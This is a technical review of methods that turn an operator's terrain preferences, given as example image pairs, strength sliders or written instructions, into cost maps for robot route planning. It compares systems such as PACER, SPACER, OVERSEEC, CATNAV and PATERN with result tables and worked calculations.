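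STERLING did poorly in Mao and colleagues' trials, but Karnan and colleagues report that it guided a robot along a three-mile trail with only two manual interventions and performed about as well as a method trained on terrain labels. In Mao's trials, all three methods learned from data that a four-legged robot had collected and then ran on a wheeled one with a different view of the ground, so PACER's advantage partly reflects its tolerance of that change.

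The main limitation of the real-robot trials is that every run used a realistic preference. They show that PACER produces cost maps precise enough for a real robot to follow, but they don't show one obeying an unusual preference or avoiding ground it had never seen. The evidence for those abilities, which set PACER apart, comes from aerial maps.

PACER also uses only color images and assumes that the ground is flat. It can score a concrete sidewalk correctly but miss the curb at its edge, because the curb is also concrete. A complete robot would need a separate source of height information.

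### What the two conditions leave out

Mao and colleagues justify PACER's training targets with two conditions that a reliable cost map has to meet. Two places must have the same cost exactly when the operator minds their terrains equally, and one place must have a lower cost than another exactly when the operator minds its terrain less.

Their proof assumes that the map's best route is also a best route under the operator's true costs. They argue that if the map ranked two routes in the wrong order, the planner might choose the worse one, which would contradict the assumption.

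This doesn't follow for a single map. Suppose three routes to the door have true costs of 1, 2 and 3, and the map assigns them costs of 1, 5 and 4. The map ranks the second and third routes in the wrong order, but the planner still takes the first, which is the best. A contradiction arises only if the two misranked routes are the only ones available. The proof therefore requires the map's costs and the true costs to give the same best route for every set of routes the robot might choose from.

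Requiring the map to match the operator's preference in every choice is reasonable for a robot that will work in many places, but it is a much stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. The map would have to match the operator on whether 30 meters of pavement is better than 10 meters of grass, and on every other combination of lengths. This is possible only if the two surfaces' costs have the same ratio on the map as they do for the operator. So the repaired proof shows that the costs must be in the right order, but its assumption also requires the right ratios. PACER's evenly spaced targets have the right order but, for nearly every operator, the wrong ratios.

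The paper's measure of map quality also ignores how much costs differ. It compares pairs of points and counts an error only if their costs are in the wrong order, so a map that gives grass a slightly higher cost than pavement scores as well as one that gives it ten times the cost.

Schwaiger and colleagues face the same limitation with their ranked image labels, so they collect more comparisons and briefly retrain a small part of their network on them. This removes PACER's limit of three pairs and lets people mark two regions as equal, which PACER's pairs can't express. However, changing a preference requires new labels and another round of training.

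### Adding a strength to each pair

The alternative is to ask how strong each preference is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people compare two robot motions with a slider instead of choosing one. In simulations and two user studies, the slider helped the robot learn people's preferences more effectively. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) defines the scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference and either end means a strong one.

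SPACER, the follow-up to PACER mentioned earlier, applies a similar idea to terrain patches. The operator gives each pair a strength *α*, from 0 for no preference up to 1. To turn strengths into costs, SPACER uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that one option wins a comparison with another. If the preferred terrain costs *H*₁ and the other costs *H*₂, the model sets the probability of choosing the first to the sigmoid of the difference, 1/(1 + e^−(*H*₂ − *H*₁)). This is 50% when the costs are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows. SPACER stretches that range to run from 0 to 1:

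(*α* + 1)/2 = sigmoid(*H*₂ − *H*₁)

Solving for the gap gives

*H*₂ − *H*₁ = ln[(1 + *α*)/(1 − *α*)]

A strength of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 75% and a cost gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. A strength of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 95% and a gap of ln 19, or about 2.94. The gap grows faster than the strength. It nearly triples as the strength rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it would have to be infinite for a strength of exactly 1.

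Strengths also have to be consistent with each other. If an operator prefers pavement to gravel with a strength of 0.5, and gravel to grass with the same strength, the two gaps in cost add up to ln 9, so the strength of pavement over grass must be 0.8. If the operator sets the slider for that third pair to 0.6, no set of costs can satisfy all three preferences.

People may not use the slider as the formula requires. The Bradley-Terry model normally describes how reliably someone picks one option over another. An operator might always pick pavement over grass and yet accept only a tiny detour to stay on it. The model can't represent this combination of a probability near 100% and a small cost gap. User studies would need to test whether operators can give sensible strengths, and Mao and colleagues leave even the simpler question of how easily people can use PACER's pairs to future work.

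### What a strength can and cannot fix

If costs have to stay between 0 and 1, as PACER's do, the largest possible gap is 1, so the formula can't give a strength above (e − 1)/(e + 1), or about 0.46. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.9 both exceed this limit, so for either one, a map could only push the two costs to opposite ends of the range.

Rescaling avoids this. Dividing all the costs by 2.94 turns the gaps of 1.10 and 2.94 into 0.37 and 1, which preserves their ratio. But after rescaling, only the relative strengths of the preferences affect the map. If the context contains a single pair, a strength of 0.5 gives the same rescaled map as a strength of 0.9.

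Even with rescaling, the formula fixes only the difference between two costs, while the planner's choice of route depends on their ratio, as the grass shortcut showed. A strength of 0.5 fits costs per meter of 0.1 for pavement and 1.2 for grass, which would send the robot along the 30 meters of pavement. It also fits 1 for pavement and 2.1 for grass, which would send the robot across the 10 meters of grass.

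SPACER's training loss has two terms. The first rewards maps whose costs follow the preferences in the context. The second sets the overall level of the costs, which the preferences alone don't determine. It compares each pixel's predicted cost with a target, using the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The developers weighted the terms so that the first was about five times as large.

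The developers tested networks on images from three drives in places not covered in training. The average error per pixel was 0.12 when they trained with both the pixel term and the preference term. With the pixel term alone it rose to 0.15, because that term gave too weak a signal about the preference. With the preference term alone, the network appeared to follow the preferences, but training was unstable and the costs grew so large that the average error reached 1.21. Dividing the costs by the largest one reduced the error to 0.14. The developers attribute the growth to the fact that nothing restrained the size of the costs. The formula may also contribute, since some of their examples use a strength of 1.

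These figures come from networks trained only on synthetic data. Training on real drives gave nearly the same result with both terms, 0.1157 against 0.1205. The developers therefore dropped real data, so SPACER skips PACER's first phase of realistic preferences. That removes one source of the prior that overrode the operator, although it probably leaves SPACER with less to fall back on when the context is uninformative.

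### How far strengths improve the routes

The developers compared SPACER with PACER and two versions of CLIPSeg, the text-prompted model described earlier, on seven aerial maps. They kept the preference order of the terrains fixed on each map and varied the strength of the preferences. One version of CLIPSeg gave each pixel the cost of its most probable label. The other averaged the labels' costs, weighted by how strongly each label matched the pixel. Both received the true cost of every class, which is more information than SPACER's operator has to provide. The table shows average regret under the operator's true costs.

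| Map | SPACER | PACER | CLIPSeg, weighted | CLIPSeg, top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (typical appearance) | 1.40 | 9.55 | 12.78 | 9.56 |
| 2 (typical) | 1.05 | 5.81 | 6.23 | 8.13 |
| 3 (typical) | 0.90 | 2.82 | 3.83 | 1.78 |
| 4 (unusual appearance) | 3.77 | 4.46 | 33.52 | 40.66 |
| 5 (unusual) | 25.50 | 6.80 | 13.29 | 71.58 |
| 6 (unusual) | 16.19 | 7.71 | 302.44 | 241.27 |
| 7 (unusual) | 7.46 | 71.67 | 60.15 | 63.43 |

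SPACER has the lowest regret on five of the seven maps. On the three maps where terrain looks as people would expect, its regret is between a seventh and a third of PACER's.

The results are less clear on the four maps where terrain looks unusual, such as vegetation that isn't green. PACER does better on maps 5 and 6, by a wide margin on map 5. SPACER's large advantage over the four maps comes from map 7 alone. Across the six maps other than map 7, regret totals 37 for PACER and 49 for SPACER. The developers attribute PACER's two wins to peculiarities of the maps or the random starting point of training, not to a systematic weakness in SPACER. That could be right, but testing it would require several training runs of each system.

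The comparison with CLIPSeg is the stronger evidence for using example images. On maps 4, 6 and 7, CLIPSeg's regret is 8 to 19 times SPACER's, even though CLIPSeg was given the true costs. On map 5, however, the weighted version of CLIPSeg did better than SPACER. A patch cut from the map shows what the vegetation there looks like, whereas a word such as "grass" suggests only how grass typically looks.

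The developers also calculated regret from each system's own predicted costs, and the weighted version of CLIPSeg did very well by this measure on several maps. Its predicted cost maps were so blurred that every route cost nearly the same, so the true best route looked only slightly worse than the one it chose. A system can therefore have low regret by this measure and still choose very poor routes.

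All these results depend on a favorable adjustment. Before planning, the developers stretched and shifted each predicted map so that its lowest and highest costs matched the lowest and highest true costs. This supplies the overall level and range, which the preference strengths don't determine. On a map with only two terrains, the adjustment would give any correctly ordered map exactly the right costs, and the strengths would make no difference. With more terrains, the results test only the costs of those in between. Suppose the true costs are 0.1 for pavement, 0.2 for gravel and 0.5 for grass. After the adjustment, gravel costs 0.3 on an evenly spaced map but can cost 0.2 on a map that reflects the strengths. In the field, someone would have to supply the lowest and highest true costs, and an operator who can do that already has much of the information needed for a cost table.

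A test on the off-road dataset RELLIS-3D measured the costs directly, with the same adjustment. Over three preferences, SPACER's average error per pixel was between 0.10 and 0.14, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for PACER. A conventional classifier trained on SPACER's synthetic data had an error of about 0.3. PACER received the order but not the strengths, but the developers attribute part of its error to a context too short for so many terrains, so the difference between the two systems can't be credited to strengths alone.

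A classifier trained on RELLIS-3D itself did best by far, with an error of 0.03 to 0.04, partly because it had learned the labeling habits behind the test's reference labels. The developers found so many mislabeled regions in the dataset that they restricted the test to 860 images. This makes the reference costs more trustworthy, but the results may not hold for the rest of the dataset. Grass covers 68% of the pixels, so the average error mostly reflects how well each method estimated the cost of grass.

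SPACER's regret figures come from simulated planning, and a fast vehicle would be a harder test. In *AlphaTruck*, Rana, Thorpe and colleagues (2026) describe a one-fifth-scale truck that drives off-road at 6 to 10 meters per second. They name PACER and SPACER as ways for an operator to supply preferences at deployment, but the truck currently uses CLIPSeg for terrain information. Computing time is unlikely to fully explain that choice, because SPACER and CLIPSeg both take just under 0.06 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and PACER takes 0.012. At top speed the truck covers more than half a meter in 0.06 seconds, and Rana and colleagues note that an error in the cost map at high speed means a crash instead of a detour.

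## Preferences given in words and turned into cost maps

Example pictures can show which terrain an operator means, but a sentence can also express a rule such as "keep to the side of the road" or a fact such as "the river is dry", which pictures can't. But a planner needs a cost for every cell of its map, and a sentence usually contains no numbers or locations. So a system that accepts written preferences has to find the things the sentence names and turn a phrase like "grass is fine" into a cost per meter.

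### Language models that write robot code

In *Code as Policies* (2022), a robotics group at Google had a language model write the robot's program. They showed the model a few commands, each written as a comment above the code that carries it out. Given a new command, the model wrote code that passed the output of an object detector to ready-made movement functions.

*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach to fill in maps for a planner. Given the instruction "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", GPT-4 writes Python code that calls an open-vocabulary detector to find the handle and the vase. The code then fills in two three-dimensional maps, each 100 cells along a side. One attracts the gripper to the area around the handle, and the other repels it from the area around the vase. Before searching for a path, the planner rescales both maps and gives attraction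 twice the weight of avoidance. This ratio is fixed, so the operator's words determine which areas the gripper avoids but not how strongly avoidance counts against reaching the handle.

Later systems differ in how much freedom they leave the language model. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes several that still generate programs, but constrain how the programs run or keep their logic open to inspection. *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang et al., 2026) has the model fill in a form instead. For each rule, the model enters an object, a side to pass it on, a speed, and whether the robot may cross it. A form is easy to check, but an operator can't use this one to say that roads are better than grass, because ground the robot may cross gets a cost-map value of 100 and ground it may not cross gets 255.

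Another survey, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), identifies physical grounding as the main bottleneck for generated robot code, because code is discrete and symbolic while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random. For cost maps, much of this problem is finding the named things. If the detector outlines the wrong ground as "mulch", a program that correctly assigns mulch a high cost will apply that cost in the wrong place.

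### One instruction, step by step

OVERSEEC, by Rana and colleagues, has the language model write code. It works on satellite images at ten centimeters per pixel and plans long routes before the robot sets out. One test instruction was to prefer roads and trails, treat grass as fine, and avoid the baseball field as much as possible.

First, a language model (Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters) lists the things named in the instruction: roads, trails, grass and the baseball field. The software adds a default set of classes in case the operator forgot something common.

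CLIPSeg then scores each pixel for each class. A satellite image is too large for it, so the software cuts the image into overlapping tiles and averages the scores where the tiles overlap. Pixels that score above the class's threshold (0.4 for thin features such as trails, 0.8 for broad areas such as grass) form that class's mask.

These masks have ragged edges and gaps, so a variant of the Segment Anything Model redraws them, using each rough mask as a hint. Redrawing raised the overlap score against hand-drawn labels (1 is a perfect match) from 0.54 to 0.57 for roads and trails, but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.62 for trees, from 0.58 to 0.52 for grass, and slightly for water. Redrawing may suit a planner that depends on unbroken roads, but an operator who mainly wants to avoid a particular surface might do better without it.

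Finally, the language model writes a function that turns the masks into costs. It chooses a weight *w* for each class, with lower weights for preferred terrain. The function then adds up the contributions at each pixel:

cost = Σ *w* × *M* × *P*

Here *M* is 1 inside the class's mask and 0 outside it, and *P* is the detector's probability for that class at that pixel.

Because the function adds the contributions of each class, it needs a rule for when one class is a subset of another. A baseball field is mostly grass, so its pixels may belong to both masks. Suppose an operator dislikes grass but accepts the field, and the model assigns grass a weight of 0.8 and the field a weight of 0.2. If the detector is certain that a pixel belongs to both classes, its cost is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, higher than the 0.8 for ordinary grass. OVERSEEC therefore prompts the language model to identify such subsets and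 removes the field from the grass mask, which leaves the field with a cost of 0.2. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may miss more complex relationships.

The generated code can also change the shape of a mask. It puts the lowest costs along the centerline for "stay on the center of the road" and along the edges for "stay on the side of the road".

Pixels outside every mask get the highest cost on the map. If the detector misses a bed of mulch and no other mask covers it, the planner will still treat it as bad ground. The rule also penalizes good road that the detector misses. It doesn't help if the grass mask spreads over the mulch, because those pixels then get the cost of grass.

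### What the weights can and cannot express

The language model has to choose numbers that the operator never gave. Suppose it assigns a weight of 0.5 to grass and 0.9 to the baseball field. The planner will then go around the field on grass only if the detour is less than 1.8 times as long as the direct route. An operator who wrote "as much as possible" probably meant a stronger preference. The language model could express that by lowering the weight of grass, but it would have to reason about the ratios between weights as well as their order.

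Multiplying by the detector's probability causes a different problem. Suppose the operator forbids crossing a fence, so the fence has the maximum weight of 1.0, and grass has a weight of 0.5. Fences are thin and hard to detect, so the probability might be only 0.45, while the grass beside the fence has a probability of 0.95. The costs are then:

- fence: 1.0 × 0.45 = 0.45
- grass: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

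The forbidden fence gets a lower cost than the permitted grass because the formula treats doubt about a fence as if the alternative were zero-cost ground. If the fence's pixels also belonged to the grass mask, the two costs would be added and the fence would have the higher cost. If the alternative is grass, the expected cost of the fence pixel is 0.45 × 1.0 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.73, which correctly ranks the fence above the grass.

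Even with correct probabilities, the robot could still cross the fence. At ten centimeters per pixel, a fence might be two pixels wide, so crossing it at the full cost of 1.0 per pixel would add 2 to the route, the same as four pixels of grass. Unless the planner treats the top cost as impassable, it will cross the fence to avoid even a short detour. A prohibition needs a separate value that the planner always treats as impassable, like the one Nav2 reserves for solid obstacles.

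### Scoring routes by rank

To test OVERSEEC, Rana and colleagues needed to score routes against a sentence, which doesn't specify exact costs. They ranked the terrains instead. For the baseball instruction, roads and trails rank 1, grass 2, the baseball field 3, trees 4 and buildings 5. If *R* is the rank of the terrain at a pixel, the Ranked Regret Path Integral of a route is

RRPI = Σ (*R* − 1)

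over all the pixels the route crosses. A route over 100 pixels of trail, 20 of grass and 5 of baseball field scores 0 + 20 + 10 = 30, and lower is better.

The researchers compared OVERSEEC with two versions of itself in which a network with fixed labels replaced CLIPSeg. They trained these networks on 6,000 image patches labeled from OpenStreetMap. On each map, they planned routes between 50 random pairs of points. The table shows the average scores, with routes planned from hand-drawn labels as a reference.

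| Map | Hand-drawn labels | OVERSEEC | Fixed labels (SegFormer) | Fixed labels (DINO-UNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar region 1 | 889.2 | 2379.9 | 2424.6 | 2613.3 |
| Familiar region 2 | 634.3 | 2118.2 | 1923.8 | 2214.2 |
| New region, familiar classes | 249.1 | 1573.8 | 2044.4 | 4372.4 |
| New region, baseball field in the instruction | 473.7 | 1881.5 | 2949.7 | 3103.8 |

The last row tests an instruction that includes a baseball field, a class the fixed-label networks had never learned. They couldn't detect it, so that part of the instruction had no effect on their maps. OVERSEEC's score is 36% lower than that of the better of the two networks. Some of this advantage probably isn't due to the new class, because OVERSEEC also scored 23% lower in a new region where every class was familiar. CLIPSeg learned from far more varied images, which helps it recognize ordinary terrain in unfamiliar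 places.

OVERSEEC lost its advantage on maps that matched the training data. It was barely ahead on the first of these maps and about 10% worse than the SegFormer version on the second. An operator with a stable list of terrains and a labeled map of the area has little to gain from open vocabulary.

All the systems were far from the reference. On the baseball map, OVERSEEC's routes were shorter than those planned from hand-drawn labels (an average of 2,773 pixels, compared with about 3,237), but OVERSEEC's score was four times as high. Its routes saved distance by crossing ground that a planner with the correct labels would have gone around. The reference score isn't zero, partly because some of the random points presumably lay among trees or on buildings.

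The score is also a crude measure of what the operator wants. It spaces the ranks evenly, so driving through a building counts as only twice as bad as driving over the baseball field. And it isn't regret as used earlier, because it doesn't subtract the score of the best route. Subtracting the reference score gives a rough regret of 1,408 for OVERSEEC and 2,476 for the SegFormer version.

### Does changing the words change the route?

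As PACER's inverted preferences demonstrated, we can't tell whether a system is following an instruction if the instruction matches common sense. Rana and colleagues ran a similar check by giving OVERSEEC different instructions for the same map. Three annotators per instruction drew the routes they would take, and the researchers measured the average distance from each point on OVERSEEC's route to the nearest point on any annotator's route.

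| Instruction to OVERSEEC | Distance to human routes for the same instruction | Distance to human routes for the other instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the electric tower | 16 pixels | 173 pixels |
| Can go under the electric tower | 55 pixels | 256 pixels |
| Avoid the river | 164 pixels | 893 pixels |
| The river is dry | 152 pixels | 351 pixels |

In every case, OVERSEEC's route was closer to the routes people drew for the same instruction than to those they drew for the other one. The instruction "The river is dry" states no preference, so the language model had to infer that a robot can cross a dry river and then lower the cost of a class it would normally treat as dangerous.

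These comparisons also partly test the size of the costs, since people who draw a route decide how long a detour is worth making. But three annotators are too few to show how much reasonable people differ. The measure is also lenient, because a route that followed one annotator's route halfway and then switched to another's would score well even if nobody would have chosen it. Even by this lenient measure, the river routes were about 15 meters from the nearest human route on average.

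### Written comparisons as a starting point

OVERSEEC relies on words for the whole preference. Schwaiger and colleagues use words to set rough initial values, which people can later correct by labeling images.

The method starts with 307 comparisons written by a language model, such as "asphalt is easier to cross than mud", which cover 73 descriptions of terrain. A vision-language encoder turns each description into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm groups the embeddings around 16 directions called prototypes. Training then gives each prototype *k* a value *tₖ* between 0 (impassable) and 1 (easy). For each comparison, it pushes the score of the easier terrain above that of the harder one until the two scores differ by at least 0.5.

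To score a patch of ground, the estimator takes its embedding *x* and calculates how strongly it belongs to each prototype:

*πₖ*(*x*) = exp(*κ* × *cₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*κ* × *cⱼ*)

Here *cₖ* is the cosine similarity between the patch and prototype *k*. The shares *πₖ* add up to 1, and the score is the average of the prototypes' values, weighted by these shares:

*s*(*x*) = Σ *πₖ*(*x*) *tₖ*

Suppose a patch belongs 20% to a prototype near "asphalt" with a value of 0.95, 70% to one near "grass" with 0.5, and 10% to one near "wall" with 0.05. Its score is 0.19 + 0.35 + 0.005, or about 0.55. Mulch is scored the same way, based on which prototypes its embedding resembles, even if no comparison mentioned it.

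The number *κ* controls how sharply the estimator favors the closest prototype. If a patch has cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 with two prototypes, a *κ* of 20 splits it 73% to 27%, while a *κ* of 100 assigns more than 99% to the first. Images match the prototypes less distinctly than text does, so a *κ* fitted on text would spread every patch across several prototypes and push all scores toward the average. Schwaiger and colleagues raise *κ* until the estimator assigns unlabeled images, on average, as sharply as it assigns the original descriptions.

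The second stage uses human judgments about pairs of points in images to adjust the values, the sharpness and the prototypes' directions. The table shows how often each version disagreed with people on the off-road test described earlier. Two scores count as different only if they differ by more than the gap shown.

| Estimator | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt "tarmac" | 23.9% | 34.4% | 35.0% |
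| Written comparisons only | 27.0% | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| Image labels only | 18.4% | 12.8% | 22.8% |
| Written comparisons, then image labels | 17.1% | 12.3% | 21.8% |

The written comparisons alone improved only modestly on the 35% error from calling every pair equal. At the smallest gap, they did worse than the single word "tarmac", although the researchers had picked that word because it worked best on this test. Labels made a much larger difference. With the full training set of almost 20,000 labels, used in the last two rows, starting from words improved the result by about one percentage point. At the two larger gaps, the benefit was clearer with few labels, which is all an operator in the field is likely to have.

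Using more comparisons didn't help. The researchers built a second collection with 363 descriptions and trained on subsets of it, from 521 comparisons to 27,281. Every subset did worse than the original 307 comparisons at every gap. At the largest gap, each was wrong on about 34.9% of pairs, almost exactly the error of calling everything equal. This suggests that the choice of descriptions matters more than their number, and Schwaiger and colleagues propose tailoring them to the robot's intended use. The result doesn't show that fewer comparisons are better in general, because the original ones came from a separate, smaller vocabulary.

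In principle, an operator can inspect the estimator by reading 16 values. The prototypes have no names after training, so the researchers used software to find the words closest to each one. Most of the matches they highlight are sensible, with high values for "asphalt" and "soil" and low ones for "building" and "retaining wall". But a prototype described as "ditch" also has a high value, and the description of another changed from "sky" to "motorcycle" after training on images. The robot wouldn't necessarily drive into a ditch, because the name may be wrong rather than the value, but an operator reading the list couldn't tell which.

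The tests also compare the estimator only with ordinary human judgments about what is easy to cross. They show that written comparisons can supply common sense, but do not examine whether an operator can use such comparisons to impose an unusual preference, such as keeping off drivable mulch.

### Asking a model to judge the ground directly

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can assign the costs itself based on the scene, so the operator doesn't have to name anything in advance.

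*CATNAV* (Potnis, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) sends a camera image and a description of the robot to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Gemini returns a list of the objects it detects, each with a risk from 0 to 1, and CLIPSeg finds the corresponding pixels. CATNAV avoids the problem with the fence by picking the class with the highest product of risk and probability for each pixel, then assigning the pixel that class's full risk. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.35 for a fence with a risk of 1.0, and 0.6 for grass with a risk of 0.5. The products are 0.35 and 0.30, so the pixel gets the fence's full risk of 1.0, provided that 0.35 is above the confidence threshold.

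Pixels that don't match any class with enough confidence get a cost of zero, the opposite of OVERSEEC's rule. A bed of mulch that CLIPSeg misses therefore has zero cost, but the robot can at least keep moving when CLIPSeg misses a patch of pavement.

The operator's preference enters later. The planner proposes four paths and draws them on the camera image in different colors, and Gemini picks one based on an instruction such as "stay left". Because this step uses the original image again, it can correct some mistakes in the cost map, but only if one of the four paths is acceptable.

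Because queries to a large model are slow, CATNAV stores past risk assessments and reuses them when a new image has a similar CLIP embedding. With the best settings, the average latency was 3.7 seconds, compared with 17.4 seconds when the settings effectively turned the cache off. The robot moves at up to 0.75 meters per second, so it could cover almost 3 meters during the shorter delay and about 13 during the longer one. However, the cache can cause CATNAV to miss new objects. If there is a new sheet of paper on the floor of a familiar corridor, the image may still be similar enough for the software to reuse the old assessment, which doesn't include paper.

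Potnis and colleagues compared CATNAV with OmniVLA, a vision-language-action model that maps images and instructions directly to motion, on a four-legged robot. Over five tasks with ten trials each, CATNAV reached the goal in 68% of trials and OmniVLA in 58%, a difference of five trials out of 50. When told to avoid walking on paper, CATNAV still did so in 30% of trials, compared with 70% for OmniVLA. When the robot had to avoid benches, CATNAV hit them in three trials and OmniVLA in two. The researchers suspect that the cost map underestimates the risk of distant, narrow obstacles.

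*ZeST* (Gummadi, Gasparino and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into numbered regions of similar color and asks GPT-4o how easily the robot could cross each one, instead of using a list of category names. The prompt describes the robot and gives reference values for a few kinds of terrain. The answers vary from one query to the next, so ZeST treats each answer as a noisy measurement and combines them into a probability distribution for each map cell. Cells with few measurements have a wide distribution. The planner favors places the robot has observed often, and the robot slows down in places it has observed little.

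Slowing down also gives GPT-4o time to respond. Most queries took 1 to 2.5 seconds and a few took up to 5. Each response covers the ground up to 10 meters ahead, so the robot can keep driving on its existing map while it waits.

ZeST reached the goal in all ten indoor runs and all five outdoor runs, while the better of two rival methods reached it in five indoor and three outdoor runs. The ten indoor runs all began at the same place and had only one passable route, so they mostly show that ZeST can solve that one problem reliably. Combining GPT-4o's answers corrects only for random variation. If GPT-4o consistently misclassifies thin ice as pavement, more queries will increase the confidence assigned to the wrong value in the map.

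ZeST's runs and CATNAV's risk lists measure the model's own judgment of what is safe for the robot, not how well it follows an operator's preference about terrain. An operator could add "treat mulch as 0.1" to ZeST's reference values, but it is unclear how faithfully GPT-4o would apply it.

### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

Most of these systems split the work into stages, and the main argument for this is that people can inspect and replace each stage. OVERSEEC's interface lets an operator see which classes the language model extracted, look at the masks, edit the preferences and reuse the masks for a new instruction.

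The drawback is that later stages usually use the output of earlier ones without checking it. If translating the sentence, finding the terrain and planning the route each succeeded 90% of the time, and failures were independent, the whole chain would succeed only 73% of the time.

Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to Nav2*, tested the first of these steps. They wrote 150 commands for a warehouse robot and had four small language models translate them into a structured form that lists destinations, forbidden zones, zone costs and distances to keep from people. A separate program checked each translation before passing it to Nav2. Depending on the model, 107 to 142 of the translations were right. Between 3 and 20 were wrong but passed the check, and the program rejected the rest.

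One model turned a zone cost of 40 into a 40-minute ban on entering the zone. Others added unrequested stops or restrictions, which might waste time but are rarely dangerous. Of the 40 wrong translations that passed, six left out a forbidden zone or a rule about avoiding people. Even the most accurate model did this once, when it translated a command with several parts and kept the destination, the zone cost and the distance from people but dropped the forbidden zone.

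The checking program can't catch such omissions, because a form with a missing rule is still valid. It rejected all 37 faulty inputs that the researchers constructed to test it, including malformed entries, impossible values and conflicting rules, but those faults were visible in the form itself. When a command contradicts itself, a translation that drops one of the conflicting clauses can look consistent.

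Wording also affected accuracy. The weakest model got 83% of direct commands right, but only 53% of those that contained corrections or distracting details. The most accurate model fell from 100% to 87%. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and run on a modest graphics card, so larger ones would probably do better. But the researchers wrote the commands, the prompt and the reference answers, and real operators may phrase things in ways they didn't anticipate.

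Even when the translation is right, the next stage, locating the object, can fail. *NavPatch* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to correct a robot's obstacle map. The model can add a cable that the laser scanner missed, clear a curtain that the robot may push through, or widen the area around a traffic cone. A separate detector then has to find the object. Over 50 trials, the system missed 42 corrections it should have made. In many of these cases, the vision-language model had named the right object and action, but the detector failed to locate the object. The robot also keeps moving between the model's responses, so the detector may search for a cone that is no longer in view and mark something else.

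Sun and colleagues reduced these errors by requiring better evidence before changing the map. One filter rejects poor views of an object, and the other waits until several frames agree. With neither filter, 68% of the changes to the map were wrong and the robot succeeded in 70% of trials. Each filter alone reduced the share of wrong changes but lowered the success rate, to 66% and 54%. With both, 41% of the changes were wrong and the success rate rose to 86%. Waiting for agreement makes the map more stable but can also preserve a mistake, so it helps only if most of the evidence is good. Many of the remaining errors did no harm because they were away from the robot's path.

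A robot can break the operator's rules even when its cost map is correct. In Chae and colleagues' system, the rules affect the planner that chooses the overall route, but not the controller that steers around nearby obstacles. A robot that swerves to avoid a pallet could therefore enter a forbidden zone, even though its planned route avoids that zone.

Chae and colleagues suggest showing operators the translated rules beside the original instruction and asking them to confirm important changes. They haven't tested this, but it addresses the omissions that their checking program can't detect. It should work best for systems like OVERSEEC, which produce one map before the robot leaves and give the operator minutes to examine it. CATNAV can update its map up to ten times a second, so nobody can check every map before the robot acts on it, though its operator can review the instruction and the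 list of risks.

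## Extending a preference to things the operator did not mention

An operator who checks a robot's rules before it sets out can correct only the existing ones. Suppose an operator teaches a robot to pack a bag for an art class by packing a paintbrush and a sketchbook. The next week, there is molding clay on the table, which the operator never mentioned, so the robot has to work out whether to pack it.

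*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses this example to show that the answer depends on what counts as similar. Clay looks nothing like a paintbrush and has an unrelated name, but both are art supplies. Without a useful measure of similarity, a system can only rely on its learned prior, as PACER does when its example pairs leave out the ground ahead. Researchers have measured similarity by how the ground feels to a robot, by an object's purpose, and by rules that a language model writes from the operator's examples.

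### Ground that feels the same

PATERN, the system that followed the trail in Austin, extends an operator's ranking to ground that looks new but on which the robot moves much as it does on familiar ground. *Wait, That Feels Familiar* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an operator who prefers concrete to loose marble rocks. Pebble pavement looks different from both, but a robot walking on it registers much the same motion as on concrete, so the operator probably prefers it to marble rocks too.

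The robot's sensors record its rotation and vertical acceleration, the angles and speeds of its joints, and how far its feet sink into the ground. One network turns two seconds of these readings into an embedding, and another network turns a picture of the same spot into another. In each set of embeddings, training groups samples of the same terrain and separates samples of different terrains. As in STERLING, a small network learns from the operator's ranking to score the pictures. PATERN adds a second small network that learns to give the sensor readings matching scores.

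The two scores usually agree on familiar ground. On pebble pavement, though, the picture might get a poor score while the sensor readings get a good one, and PATERN treats a large disagreement as a sign of new terrain. It then clusters the new sensor embeddings and looks for the nearest known cluster. If that cluster is within a set distance, the new terrain gets that cluster's rank. PATERN then retrains the picture networks with the new images and this rank, because the planner has to judge ground that the robot hasn't touched yet. PATERN needs retraining but no further input from the operator, whereas STERLING, as Karnan notes, needs the operator to rank every terrain the robot observes.

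In the main tests, a four-legged robot had learned from concrete, grass and marble rocks in daylight. Karnan and colleagues ran five trials of each method in each setting and compared the robot's path with one a person had driven. The "gap" in the table is the largest distance from a point on one path to the nearest point on the other. The last column gives results for a network trained with the operator's preferences for every terrain, including the new ones.

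| Setting | Share on preferred ground, before extending | After | Gap, before extending | After | Gap, all terrains ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble pavement, day | 94.1% | 100% | 2.31 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Same place, night | 71.6% | 98.2% | 2.29 | 1.10 | 2.74 |
| Bushes and tree shadows, day | 81.3% | 100% | 2.31 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Same place, night | 100% | 100% | 5.76 | 0.76 | 6.75 |

The gap between the robot's path and the human's is more informative here than the share of preferred ground. Karnan and colleagues warn that a robot can score well on that share without reaching its goal. In the last row, the robot stayed entirely on preferred ground before PATERN extended the ranking, but its path was far from the human's.

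By day, PATERN came close to the network that had the operator's ranking of every terrain. Its large advantage at night is harder to attribute to similarities in how terrains feel, because the other network had trained only on daytime pictures. PATERN had also gathered its extra data in the places where the researchers then tested it. The results show that it can extend a preference to terrain the operator did not rank, but they are little evidence of whether it would recognize pebble pavement on another campus.

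Night is also the easiest case for PATERN, since grass feels the same in the dark. Pebble pavement is a better test because the operator's preference for it could have been different.

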